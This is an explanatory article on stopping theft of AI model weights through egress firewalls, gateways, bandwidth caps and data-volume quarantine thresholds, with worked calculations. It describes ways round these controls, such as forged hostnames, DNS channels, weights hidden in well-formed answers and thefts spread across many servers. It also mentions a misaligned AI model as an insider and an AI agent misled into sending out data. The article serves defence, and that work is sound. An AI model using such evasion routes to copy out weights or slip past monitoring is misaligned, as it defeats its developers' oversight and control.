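# Egress firewalls and automatic quarantine for machines that hold AI model weights

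## Model weights, the machines that hold them and who might steal them

An egress firewall is a device or software rule that controls which outbound connections a computer may make. Automatic quarantine cuts a machine off from the network when its traffic crosses some limit, for instance when it sends far more data than its work would explain, but keeps it available to investigators. Both are standard computer security tools. AI developers have a particular reason to want them because the servers that hold their model weights have to send data to the outside world all day.

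Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. A language model is a very long list of these numbers, arranged in large matrices, and a comparatively short program that combines them with a user's text to compute a reply. Anyone who has both can run the model without its developer.

### What a stolen copy is good for

Most of the cost of a model lies in producing the weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival who wanted to rebuild either from scratch would also need the training data and the engineering knowledge. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights file needs only the model's architecture (the layout into which the weights fit), which the structure of the file may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model.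 RAND put the cost of that computing power in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, argues that losing control of a stolen model does far more harm than losing the investment in it. A developer that runs a model on its own machines can log conversations, filter dangerous requests and close the accounts of people who misuse it, but none of these protections applies to a stolen copy. The copy will still refuse some requests, because that behaviour is trained into the weights, but a thief can remove it with further training. The developer also cannot recall a stolen copy.

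*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares weights with the research know-how behind a model, which is also worth stealing. A stolen weight file gives its holder a capability they can use at once, whereas a stolen training technique helps only someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, though it may improve every later model they build. A valuable technique can also leak through a few lines of code or an overheard phone call, which no limit on outbound data will catch. Weights are far larger, and most of what follows depends on how much larger they are.

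### How big the file is

The size of a weight file is roughly the number of parameters (the individual learned numbers) multiplied by the bits that each one takes up, divided by eight to give bytes. For a model with one trillion parameters at 8 bits each:

1,000,000,000,000 × 8 ÷ 8 = 1,000,000,000,000 bytes, or 1 terabyte.

The leading American developers don't publish the sizes of their models, so the best check on this arithmetic comes from models whose weights anyone can download. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card of a Chinese system released in July 2026, lists 2.8 trillion parameters and a 4-bit number format, which works out at 1.4 terabytes. The files take up 1.56 terabytes, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted. The difference is probably due to the shared scaling factors that such formats store alongside the 4-bit numbers, and to the parts of a model that developers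 usually leave at higher precision. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, lists 1.6 trillion parameters for its V4 Pro, which would take up 1.6 terabytes at 8 bits per parameter and half that at 4. A terabyte or two is therefore a reasonable estimate for a large model in 2026, though the number format can change the size by a factor of two for the same number of parameters.

A text answer of six or seven hundred English words takes up about 4 kilobytes. A 1-terabyte file of model weights holds as much data as 250 million such answers, so sending it out in one piece would produce traffic very different from a server's usual replies to customers.

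### Where the copies sit

A developer always has more than one copy of its model weights. RAND distinguishes five settings in which weights need protection: training, research on trained models, internal use by the developer's staff, public service through an API (the interface through which customers' software sends requests), and installations that a separate organisation runs on its own premises. Developers also have stored copies, backups and stray copies. Thiergart said in May 2025 that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, though she expected developers to scale that back.

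Many of these machines belong to companies other than the model's developer. According to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spreads its computing across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and other providers. A machine needs a model's weights in its memory to run the model, so a developer that rents servers to answer customers must put the weights on them, and some of the provider's technicians work close to those servers.

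These places differ in how much data they need to send to the outside world. A storage system has to deliver weights only to the machines that load them. A training cluster exchanges enormous amounts of data internally, and sometimes with other sites, but doesn't serve customers. An inference server, which holds the weights and computes the model's answers, is harder to restrict because its purpose is to send results out, so it gets most of the attention here. Guarding it well achieves little if a less protected copy of the weights exists elsewhere. RAND lists additional, less secure copies among the routes by which thieves reach sensitive data.

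### The stages of a theft

In outline, an outsider who wants the weights has to get through four stages:

1. entry, which means gaining a foothold somewhere in the organisation, on a machine or through a person;
2. movement through the network towards the systems that matter;
3. access to the weights themselves;
4. removal of the data, which security engineers call exfiltration.

RAND counts 38 kinds of attack that could help someone steal model weights, in nine categories that range from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in. Its experts found evidence that attackers had already used the vast majority of them against some target. A defender who tries to close every way in will miss something if the attacker is skilled enough.

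Egress controls act on the fourth stage, on the assumption that earlier defences have failed to keep an intruder out or stop one from reading the weights. They are attractive because, however the intruder got in, a terabyte or so of data still has to leave. If it leaves over the network, it must pass a point that the defender can watch and restrict. A firewall can't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a storage drive, so that defence has to come from guards, locks and disabled ports.

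A competitor can copy a model's capabilities without taking its weight files by asking the model large numbers of questions and training its own system on the answers, which is called distillation. In September 2026 US agencies accused six China-based companies of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, according to IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing Claude, GPT* (2026). The agencies did not allege that weight files were stolen. The accusation is good evidence that rivals want these models' capabilities, but an egress firewall is the wrong tool against distillation because every answer goes to a customer who asked for it.

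### Attackers and the five security levels

Criminals might steal weights to sell them or to extort the developer. Corporate spies would save a competitor the cost of training. For states the prize is larger, and it grows if models begin to do AI research themselves, since a stolen model could then help to build its successors. RAND sorts all of them by the resources behind an operation, and defines a security level, SL1 to SL5, for each class of attacker that a system should withstand. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the definitions in full:

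- SL1: the system can likely stop amateurs, roughly one person with limited professional skill, several days and up to $1,000.
- SL2: the system can likely stop most opportunistic professionals, roughly one capable person with several weeks and up to $10,000.
- SL3: the system can likely stop criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders, where an outside group means about ten experienced people with several months and up to $1 million.
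- SL4: the system can likely stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking organisations, each comparable to 100 specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a government's legal cover and infrastructure.
- SL5: the system could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years and up to $1 billion.

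The attacker's budget rises tenfold from SL1 to SL2, a hundredfold to SL3, tenfold to SL4 and a hundredfold to SL5. RAND's wording also gets weaker at the top, from "can likely thwart" to "could plausibly be claimed to thwart". The levels are based on interviews and workshops with about thirty specialists, so they reflect expert judgement rather than measured rates of successful attack. The specialists agreed much more closely about weak attackers than about states.

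In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard from an industry task force, aims to make it available to developers by 2028 or 2029. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and a 2026 commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts them at about SL3. Both are informed guesses that no published audit supports. If they are right, the companies have defences suited to criminals and disgruntled staff but not to a determined intelligence service.

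### Two kinds of insider

An insider is a person with legitimate access, such as an employee, a contractor or a cloud provider's technician. Insiders are hard to place on a scale built around budgets, because a lone employee has far less money and usually less hacking skill than a criminal syndicate, but may already have the access that the syndicate would spend months trying to get. RAND puts the two in the same class because robust defence against either takes similar investment, though it acknowledges that the measures only partly overlap. SL2 does not cover insiders at all, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

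Egress controls matter much more against an insider who can access the systems that process weights than against one who cannot. A recruiter at an AI company has a badge, a company laptop and an account on the internal network, which help with the first stage of a theft and perhaps part of the second. The recruiter would still have to get past every internal barrier between the office network and the servers. An engineer who maintains the inference servers already has the access that the first three stages would provide, leaving only the removal of the weights to prevent.

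They also fail more easily against the engineer, who may know the thresholds or have the authority to change them. This is one reason the draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires two people to approve critical operations on the most sensitive models. It also sorts staff into five sensitivity levels by access, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring at each higher level. A developer can also reduce the number of people who have the engineer's access. Most work with a model does not require the ability to read out the whole file, as RAND points out. Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them leaves many people who would otherwise have the engineer's access with no more ability to copy the weights than the recruiter has.

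The line between insiders and outsiders is blurry. States and criminals can bribe or blackmail employees, or get their own candidates hired, and an intruder with a stolen password appears on the network as the employee who owns it. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers called for tighter controls on employees' access after an alleged attempt to make secret recordings at OpenAI. The draft SL5 standard also counts a misaligned AI model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, as a form of insider threat. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) take the same view of models in government and other high-stakes settings.

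### What favours the defender, and what does not

The size of model weights helps defenders, because RAND's analysis assumes that leading models run to terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. Inference servers also have predictable traffic. An office computer may contact thousands of websites for reasons nobody could list in advance, whereas an inference server receives requests and returns answers, usually through a few known machines. The answers themselves are partly predictable. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model's answers come from a well-defined computation. Someone with a trusted copy of the model can therefore repeat the computation and check whether the model would have given a particular answer. The match is never perfect, because small numerical differences between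 runs can change the text, but few other kinds of network traffic can be checked this way at all.

However, customers expect a commercial model to be online at all hours, so the developer cannot simply unplug the server that runs it, and a mistaken quarantine cuts off paying users. The server's legitimate traffic can also be large. A single answer is tiny compared with a weight file, but Rinberg and colleagues estimate that hundreds of gigabytes often flow in and out of an inference provider's data centres each day. At 1,000 gigabytes a day, a day's output is as large as a 1-terabyte model. An attacker who could disguise the weights as ordinary answers would have plenty of traffic to hide them in.

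The difficulty is smaller for models that a developer keeps for its own use. These models have no outside customers to serve, so they can run on a network with no external connection, as the draft SL5 standard proposes. They may also need the protection more. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that they include versions tuned for dangerous abilities and versions without safeguards, so a thief would not have to remove any.

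An egress limit that fails to prevent a leak can still be worth having if it makes the leak much slower. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish leaks by speed. A very fast leak, spread over many servers at once, could finish before any human reacts. One that takes days or weeks gives security staff time to find it and step in. One that takes months or years may deliver a model that nobody wants any more.

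## How an egress firewall limits what a weight server can send

Computers on a network exchange data in packets of up to about 1,500 bytes. Each packet carries the sender's address, the destination's address and a number that indicates the kind of service. Sending a 1-terabyte weight file would take nearly 700 million packets. An intruder who controls an inference server and can read the weights in its memory could run a program that tries to send the first of these packets to a computer abroad. The firewall's rules, which someone must have written in advance, determine whether the packet gets there.

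Often nobody has restricted outbound traffic. A new network on Google's cloud has a built-in rule that lets any machine send to any destination, according to Google Cloud's *Allow egress traffic using a global network firewall policy*. *Ingress Filtering*, a manual page from Netgate, which makes the pfSense firewall, describes the same open default in nearly all comparable products and attributes it to customer expectations. Either default would let all 700 million packets leave.

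### Default deny and the allow-list

A firewall set to default deny blocks every connection that no rule expressly permits. *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* (2009), from the US standards agency NIST, recommends this for both incoming and outgoing traffic. *Ingress & Egress Filtering*, from the Irish government's cybersecurity centre, considers it best practice. NIST notes that most organisations are less strict about outgoing traffic because their staff use applications on millions of outside machines. That reason doesn't apply to an inference server, because nobody uses it to browse the web.

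The allow-list, the set of permitted exceptions, should specify senders as well as destinations. STIG Viewer's *Firewall Security Requirements Guide* (2025), a copy of US military requirements, says traffic should flow only from authorised sources to authorised destinations. The order of the rules also matters. Google's built-in rule that allows everything has priority 65535, so the firewall checks it last. Databricks, a data-processing company, tells customers who run its software on Google's cloud to add a rule at priority 1100 that denies everything, and to put the permitted destinations at 1000 to 1099 so the firewall checks them first. If a customer places the deny rule too early, the firewall cuts off services that the machines need, and the whole workspace stops working.

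With these rules in place, the firewall blocks the intruder's packet because its destination is not on the list. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes the same outcome in a hypothetical case where an attacker manipulates an AI agent into sending training data to an outside address. The firewall checks where the data is going, so it works the same way whether a person, a virus or a misled AI agent sent it.

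An allow-list does not stop data from going to a destination on the list, so its entries must be chosen carefully. Numerical addresses are a poor way to identify a large service, because they change as the service adds and drops machines throughout the day. AWS's *Restricting a VPC's outbound traffic* (a VPC is a customer's private network inside the cloud) therefore recommends hostnames, such as storage.example.com, for such services. The firewall can read the hostname from a label at the start of an encrypted connection. However, the sending machine writes that label, so a compromised machine could get past a filter that checks nothing else by putting an allowed hostname there.

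Cloud storage is harder for a firewall to control because a developer's servers may need to reach the same storage service where a thief can rent space, often under the same hostname. Cloud providers sell a separate control, a perimeter that checks whose storage a request concerns. InfoQ, a trade publication, reports that a properly configured perimeter on Google's cloud stops even a compromised machine from copying data into an outsider's storage. Google's perimeter covers only the Google services that support it, not network traffic in general, so a firewall is still needed.

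A server usually has several network connections, including a management connection that technicians use to restart and repair it. A US military requirement reproduced by STIGAview calls for an outbound filter on every connection, including the management connection. If the filter covers only the connection that carries customer traffic, an intruder can send packets out through another.

### Name lookups

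Before a machine contacts another computer by name, it looks up the numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. The query is an outgoing message that can carry a little data, and it may bypass the firewall. On Amazon's cloud, lookups go through a separate service, which AWS's *Centralized egress* tells customers to treat as another way out of their network, with its own filter.

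The filter, like the firewall, can deny by default. AWS's *Egress Controls with Amazon Route 53 DNS Resolver Firewall* describes a configuration in which the service answers queries only about domains that the customer has expressly trusted. An inference server that communicates only with the developer's own machines doesn't need to look up outside names. Customers can't block every such path themselves, though. Whatever rules the customer writes, Google Cloud always lets a virtual machine communicate with its metadata server, which supplies configuration details.

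### A gateway as the only exit

Default deny, the allow-list and the name filter all govern connections that the server starts. The answer to a customer goes back along the connection that the customer's request opened. Firewalls keep a table of the connections they have accepted and let the replies through automatically. A server with a perfect default-deny rule can therefore still send data to anyone whose request reaches it.

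A gateway is a separate machine that passes customers' requests to the inference server and returns the answers. The inference server then needs no route to the internet, so an intruder on it can send packets only to the gateway. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the agency's general catalogue of security measures, calls for authenticated intermediaries of this kind for outgoing traffic. It also calls for organisations to limit the number of their external connections, because fewer connections are easier to monitor.

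The gateway is itself a target, because an intruder who takes it over can switch off its checks. It should therefore hold no weights and have different administrators from the inference servers. Under the catalogue, a boundary device must not let information out because it has failed, so a broken gateway takes the inference service offline. Developers can reduce this downtime by keeping a second gateway on standby.

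### Format checks and matching answers to requests

The intruder now has to send the weights through the gateway, and the simplest test there is to check each message's format. An answer from a language model should be text in a known structure, with valid characters and no longer than the customer's request allowed. A gateway that enforces the structure will reject a raw block of weights. NIST's catalogue advises against telling the sender why a message failed, because the explanation would help an attacker work out the rules.

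Format checks work only on data that the checking device can read. NIST's firewall handbook warns that encryption and tunnelling, in which one kind of traffic travels inside another, hide content from a firewall. The gateway must therefore decrypt the traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again for the customer. During inspection, the gateway holds the customer's conversation in readable form, which is another reason to guard the gateway well.

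Correctly formatted output can still carry stolen data, so some filters look for suspicious patterns, such as long runs of digits, or for text to which a second language model assigns low probability. Rinberg and colleagues treat both as low-effort first defences and expect a capable attacker to get past them by encoding the data differently.

Their scheme also requires every message that leaves the data centre to answer a request that came in. A gateway can enforce this by giving each request an identifier and accepting only answers that carry the identifier of an open request. Once the answer is complete, the gateway closes the request and accepts nothing more with that identifier.

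The pairing rule stops a compromised server from sending data without a request, so the thief must also send requests from outside. A 1-terabyte file is as large as about 250 million ordinary answers, so stealing it would take a comparable number of requests, or fewer requests that each produce a much longer answer. All of them would come from customer accounts that the developer can count, bill and suspend. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the attacker can still do this, with one accomplice writing the requests while another controls the server's replies. In that case, the rule only limits how much data can leave.

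The scheme from Rinberg and colleagues requires both the pairing rule and a log of every request and answer that nobody can alter afterwards. If some answers leave without being logged, or if the log shows harmless text in place of what the server sent, later checks will examine the wrong data. The log therefore belongs on the gateway or behind it, where the inference server can't write false entries.

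### The bandwidth cap

Weights hidden in well-formed answers to real requests pass every check described so far. A bandwidth cap limits how much data of any kind can leave per unit of time, whether or not it is recognised as weights.

Engineers commonly define such a cap with a rule known as the token bucket. (A token here is permission to send one byte, and has nothing to do with the pieces of words that a language model produces.) The bucket holds at most b tokens and refills at r tokens a second. Every byte that leaves uses up a token, and when the bucket is empty the device delays further packets or discards them. At the start of any period the bucket holds b tokens at most, and over t seconds it gains r × t at most, so

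data sent in t seconds ≤ b + rt.

Take a rate of 1.25 megabytes a second, which network engineers would call 10 megabits a second, and a burst allowance of 1 gigabyte. A day has 86,400 seconds:

1 GB + (1.25 MB × 86,400) = 1 GB + 108 GB = 109 GB.

Someone who sends without pause gets the burst only once. The bucket never refills, so the limit on the second day is 108 gigabytes. Over a single minute, the burst is nearly all of what they can send, because the rate adds only 75 megabytes. The burst size b therefore matters most for limiting a quick theft, and the rate r for limiting a leak that lasts for weeks.

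An ordinary answer is about 4 kilobytes, so a limit of 1.25 megabytes a second allows roughly 300 answers a second. The real figure would be lower because services usually send an answer in small fragments as the model produces it, and each fragment carries its own addressing data. Images and audio would reach the limit much faster.

The cap has to be high enough for the busiest minute of the day. At four in the morning most of that capacity is idle, and a thief could use it without slowing down customers. A developer can reduce the idle capacity by lowering the cap at night, at the risk of delaying customers when demand is unusual.

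A cap on each server also isn't enough for a large fleet. A thousand servers, each limited to 109 gigabytes a day, can together send 109 terabytes a day. The shared exit needs its own cap, based on customers' total use.

Developers can also reduce legitimate traffic to make a lower cap workable. For models in internal use, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the protected zone, sending summaries instead of full results, and moving systems that need a lot of data inside the zone. Their approach assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and they say that other controls are necessary when they aren't. A popular commercial service comes close to this exception because it may send out as much data every day as the weights contain.

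Caps can also disrupt legitimate traffic. NIST's firewall handbook describes rules that slow traffic down as "quite difficult" to write, because they can lose wanted data or cause brief failures that are hard to trace. For example, a customer's answer might stop halfway.

### Caps in software and caps in hardware

A cap is easiest to set in the operating system of the inference server, which can limit its own traffic with a few lines of configuration, but it is also weakest there. According to NIST's handbook, an attacker who gains administrator rights on a machine can disable or circumvent the firewall that runs on it. The same is true of a rate limit. The intruder in this example can already read the server's memory and may well have those rights. A cap on the server still guards against accidents and against intruders who have only an ordinary user's permissions.

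Moving the cap to a separate firewall or to the cloud provider's network prevents someone who controls only the inference server from changing it. The cap is still software, however, and an administrator of the cloud account, or a thief with that administrator's password, can change it from anywhere.

A rate cap is harder to lift when separate hardware enforces it. The strongest version is a link that physically cannot carry more than the permitted rate, so no command or stolen password can speed it up. Thiergart and colleagues choose a hardware limit for their draft SL5 standard because it holds even if nobody notices the theft. A network switch that staff can reconfigure remotely is weaker, because an intruder who reaches its control panel can reconfigure it too.

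A hardware cap works only if all the traffic passes through it, and a person in the server room can run a second cable around it. NIST's catalogue lists separate cable trays and patch panels, with restricted access to both, as a defence against unauthorised connections. Hardware caps are also inflexible. If a developer's customers double in number, it must send somebody to the building to raise the limit. A developer that rents its servers may be unable to install a hardware cap and then has to rely on the provider's limits.

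### Example rules for three kinds of machine

The rules below are an invented example for a developer that serves one large model to the public. The figures for the inference server come from the token-bucket calculation.

| Machine | Permitted outbound traffic | Cap | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference server | Answers to the gateway, each tied to an open request; read requests to the weight store; entries to the log server | 1.25 MB a second, 1 GB burst | The internet, outside name lookups, staff computers |
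| Training cluster | Traffic between its own machines; saved copies of the model to the weight store; entries to the log server | None inside the cluster | The internet; new software comes from an internal library that staff have screened |
| Researcher's workstation | Web pages through an authenticated proxy; the code library; remote sessions on research machines | A rate suited to documents and code | The weight store, the inference servers and the training cluster's storage |

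The training cluster has no cap on internal traffic because its machines must exchange huge amounts of data to work. It can do without one because it has no route to the outside. The workstation is the least restricted, which is acceptable only while it holds no weights.

NCSC Ireland points out that short lists of rules are easier to manage, and the list for an inference server can be very short. Office firewalls block stray connections all the time, and nobody investigates most of them. But if a server with three permitted destinations tries to reach a fourth, either someone has made a mistake or an intruder has access to the server.

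### Releases, backups and training across sites

Some transfers of whole models are legitimate, since a new release has to get from the training cluster to every site that serves customers. The inference server's cap of 1.25 megabytes a second, at which a 1-terabyte file would take more than nine days, doesn't slow these transfers because it applies only to data leaving that server. The outbound traffic comes from the weight store, which needs a fast route to each inference site. That route is the quickest way for weights to leave the building, so it should have the strictest rules: a fixed list of receiving machines, encryption with keys that only those machines hold, and no standing permission to send.

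Backups raise the same issue, with the difference that the receiving site may be one that few people visit or watch.

For the most sensitive models, Thiergart and colleagues would take bulk transfers off the network. Any transfer above the outbound limit of a weight enclave, the isolated zone that contains the systems with direct access to the weights, would travel on encrypted drives under physical guard, so the limit would need no exceptions.

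Training one model in several data centres at once is difficult under either approach, because the sites must keep exchanging updates to the weights, and a full set of updates can be about as large as the model. The draft standard confines each enclave to a single facility, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make training across sites infeasible. They speculate that the sites could synchronise once a day by exchanging drives, and they list the problem as an open question. For a developer whose next model needs more power than one site can supply, the difficulty of training across sites may be the most expensive consequence of a strict egress limit.

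Somebody has to approve an exception for any bulk transfer across the network. NIST's catalogue requires organisations to record each exception to their traffic rules with its business need and how long that need will last, review exceptions at set intervals, and remove those that no longer have a business need. For a model release, the request could state the sending and receiving machines, the file size and a two-hour window. The firewall would close the route when the window ended, and staff would compare the amount of data sent with the size in the request. They would investigate if, for example, a 1-terabyte release produced 2 terabytes of traffic.

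Firewall exceptions tend to accumulate. NIST's handbook describes a firewall that starts with rules for two kinds of traffic and has far more by the end of its first year. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists reducing the exceptions to the company's controls, and the ways around them, among the work still to do.

### The insider who can edit the rules

All these checks are settings that somebody has the authority to change. An engineer who maintains the inference servers and also administers the firewall could add a destination to the allow-list, copy the weights out and then delete the rule. The firewall protects against such an engineer only as well as the procedure for changing its rules does.

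The most direct safeguard is to separate duties, so that the people who run the inference servers have no rights over the firewall and the firewall's administrators have no access to the weights. Firewall changes should also require a second person. NIST's catalogue sets out the principle that a highly critical operation should require the consent of more than one party, and describes two ways to arrange this. Two people can act at the same moment, as in the launch of a nuclear weapon, or they can carry out successive steps, with no individual able to perform more than one. The stepwise form suits firewalls better. One engineer writes the new rule, another approves it, and an automated system installs it.

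Digital signatures make the procedure enforceable. Each engineer signs rules with a personal cryptographic key, and the system rejects any rule without valid signatures from two different people. A stolen password then isn't enough to get a rule accepted, particularly if the key is on a physical device that its owner has to touch to sign.

NIST's handbook recommends logging every change to the firewall's rules, sending an immediate alert when anyone modifies or disables a rule, and regularly reviewing who made each change and why. It also suggests occasional audits by people outside the usual review team. The log should go to a separate system that the firewall's administrators can't edit, so that an engineer who deletes a rule can't also delete the record of it. NIST's catalogue also requires periodic exfiltration tests, which can reveal faulty rules even when the log shows nothing unusual.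 If a harmless dummy file gets out of the inference network, a rule is wrong.

A two-person rule fails if the two people conspire, or if one approves the other's requests without reading them. The second failure is more likely in a busy team that changes rules every day. A short allow-list that rarely changes helps, because change requests are then unusual enough for someone to read. Most companies also keep a way to override the controls when a service is down at night, and an insider can exploit it by waiting for an outage or causing one. The override should set off an alarm every time someone uses it and expire within hours.

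### The cost to researchers

Researchers object, with some reason, that such controls slow them down. They install new software every week, move large files between machines and try things that nobody foresaw when writing the allow-list. Default deny can block the connections this work needs until a researcher requests an exception and two people approve it. In a field where months matter, a developer that adopts strict controls on its own may fall behind its competitors.

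The strictest rules apply to machines where little research happens. An inference server does the same job every day, and researchers who only need the model's answers can get them through the gateway like anyone else. Researchers who study the weights themselves or train new models are more affected, because they work inside the restricted zone.

Anthropic reports that limiting outbound bandwidth forced its staff to learn how data leaves its internal systems, and that this improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. The claim is plausible, because a security team can't recognise abnormal traffic until it knows what normal traffic looks like, and an allow-list requires the team to write that down. But Anthropic gives no figures for attacks detected sooner or research time lost, and it described the controls as preliminary.

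## How data-volume thresholds trigger automatic quarantine

With a cap of 1.25 megabytes a second, stealing a 1-terabyte model from a single server takes more than nine days. The cap only slows the theft, so a volume threshold is meant to stop it before it finishes. A monitoring system counts the bytes leaving the server and compares the count with a limit. If the count exceeds the limit and the excess looks suspicious, the system cuts the server off. People then investigate and either return the server to work or replace it.

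### Counting outbound bytes

Firewalls and network switches keep a running count of the bytes that pass through each connection. A monitoring system reads the count at regular intervals, say once a minute, and subtracts the previous reading. Like the cap, the count belongs on a device outside the server, where an intruder on the server can't alter it.

A quarantine system needs to count outbound data by destination and by account as well as by server. Only a count by destination will reveal an outside address that collects a little data from each of many servers. Detecting an engineer who spreads a theft over several machines requires a count by the engineer's account. Where all answers leave through a gateway, every server sends to the same destination, so the gateway has to record how much data each customer account receives.

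The counting period matters too. Under a limit of 1 gigabyte per calendar day, a thief could send nearly a gigabyte just before midnight and the same again just after. A rolling window, which covers the most recent 24 hours, prevents this. Monitoring systems can run several windows at once, such as a one-minute window to detect sudden leaks and a one-month window to detect slow ones. Staff also have to enter approved bulk transfers in advance, or the system will flag every model release as a theft.

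### Fixed limits, baselines and running sums

A hypothetical inference server normally sends 20 megabytes an hour, with a standard deviation (the typical size of its random ups and downs) of 2 megabytes. Ten thousand such servers would make up a very large service, sending 4.8 terabytes a day. For comparison, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues' *Text compression can help secure model weights* (2026) puts OpenAI's output at about 1 terabyte of text a day.

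The simplest test is a fixed threshold, such as an alarm when more than 100 megabytes leave within an hour. An intruder who sends at the full capped rate exceeds it in just over a minute. A fixed threshold is easy to check, and an intruder can't move it by gradually changing how the server behaves. But an intruder who takes 70 megabytes an hour on top of the normal traffic never triggers the alarm.

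A baseline threshold compares each hour's traffic with what is normal for that server at that time of the day and week, so it can be much tighter. If the hourly totals follow a bell curve, a threshold of 27.4 megabytes produces one false alarm in 10,000 hours. At the first check, it catches a thief who takes 70 megabytes an hour. A thief who takes 3 megabytes an hour raises the average hourly total only to 23 megabytes, and crosses the threshold only when ordinary traffic is also high, in about one hour out of 75. On average, the theft would run for three days and leak about 225 megabytes.

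Slow leaks of this kind are what the cumulative-sum test is for. The statistician E. S. Page devised it in the 1950s for industrial quality control. It adds up small excesses instead of judging each hour separately. With x as the number of megabytes sent in the latest hour, the rule for the example server could be

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + x − 21),

with an alarm when the sum passes 20. The 21 consists of the normal 20 megabytes and an allowance of 1. In normal operation the sum loses 1 megabyte an hour on average, so it stays near zero. Three hours of 24, 22 and 25 megabytes would take it from 0 to 3, then 4, then 8. With 3 stolen megabytes in every hour, the sum grows by about 2 an hour and sets off the alarm after roughly 11 hours, when the thief has about 33 megabytes. On the same bell-curve assumption, false alarms are also rarer, at about one in 140,000 hours.

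Real traffic is less predictable, because busy hours tend to cluster and a new product feature can change the normal level overnight. A developer would therefore have to set these numbers from its own records.

An intruder can also raise a baseline gradually if the system relearns it automatically. If the intruder increased traffic by 5% a week, after a year the system would accept more than twelve times the original amount. Changes to the baseline should therefore require staff approval, and a fixed threshold should stay in place above it. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* describes the most extreme fixed limit, a cap on the combined outbound data from all inference servers, set so low that an attacker who controlled every server still couldn't get the weights out.

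The tests work best together, with a fixed threshold for sudden leaks, a cumulative sum for slow ones, and a baseline for those in between. A thief can still evade all of them by taking less than 1 megabyte an hour, but stealing a terabyte from one server at that rate would take more than a century.

### How much leaves before the cut-off

The amount lost is roughly the outbound rate multiplied by the time until the cut-off. Suppose the monitoring system reads its counters once a minute and needs another 30 seconds to decide and to change the firewall, so that up to 90 seconds pass. On a connection of 10 gigabits a second, which carries 1.25 gigabytes a second, the loss is

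1.25 GB × 90 = 112.5 GB,

or about 11% of a 1-terabyte model. With a cap of 10 megabits a second it is

1.25 MB × 90 = 112.5 MB,

or about 0.01%. If the cap permits an initial burst of 1 gigabyte, as in the token-bucket example, the loss can reach 1.1 gigabytes, and nearly all of it is the burst.

Even a fast quarantine is a poor defence without a cap, because nine servers that each sent a different part of the file for 90 seconds would deliver the whole model. The cap gives the quarantine time to stop the thief, but on its own it only postpones the loss.

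The threshold also limits how much of the cap's idle capacity a thief can use. A reader commenting on *Text compression can help secure model weights* pointed out that this capacity is available for as long as nobody reacts. In the invented example, the cap would let a server send more than 200 times its normal traffic, while the fixed threshold allows five times. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off for the thief, because taking more data makes him more likely to be caught.

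People respond much more slowly than firewalls. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors had obtained a key to its models and were using them beyond their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. That is a respectable time for people, and the contractors took no weights. But in 90 minutes, a machine can send 6.75 terabytes at 10 gigabits a second, which is several copies of a large model, compared with 6.75 gigabytes at 10 megabits a second.

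The contractors' access had also been open for several weeks before the tip arrived. The delay in the calculation starts with the first stolen byte, so a fast response helps little if the alarm comes late.

### Ten thousand servers at once

If 10,000 servers each send out 100 megabytes of the weights, they send one terabyte in total. Rinberg and colleagues use the same number of servers in their example of a very fast leak.

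In the invented fleet, a thief could spread the 100 megabytes over two hours. Each server would send 70 megabytes an hour, including its normal traffic, which is below the fixed threshold of 100. The baseline threshold would catch this at once, so a more patient thief might spread the theft over a day. Each server would send about 4 extra megabytes an hour, and about 5% of the servers would cross their baseline thresholds each hour, setting off some 500 alarms instead of the usual one. An analyst looking at any one of those alarms would see a server a few megabytes above normal and could reasonably dismiss it.

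The theft is obvious only in figures for the whole fleet, which would send out about 242 gigabytes an hour instead of 200. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) advises organisations to send logs continuously to a small number of log servers and to use software that connects related events from different sources. For a fleet that holds model weights, that software should add up the bytes sent by all the machines and count their alarms.

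A busy day can also raise output by a fifth. The monitoring system can roughly distinguish this from theft by comparing the number of bytes sent with the number of answers. If both have risen by a fifth, the cause is probably demand. If the servers are sending more bytes per answer, something else has changed, perhaps only a new model that writes longer answers. A thief whose accomplices send extra requests can make both numbers rise together, and then only statistical tests on the answers themselves are likely to help.

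Quarantining servers individually also fails against a synchronised theft. With a cap of 10 megabits a second and a delay of 90 seconds, each of the 10,000 servers loses 112.5 megabytes before its quarantine takes effect, for a total of 1.1 terabytes. The thieves would have the whole model even though every quarantine had worked as designed. A threshold on the shared exit, combined with the exit's own cap, keeps the loss far smaller. If the exit carried at most 100 megabytes a second, nearly twice the fleet's normal average, no more than 9 gigabytes could leave in the same 90 seconds.

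### Twenty-four false alarms a day

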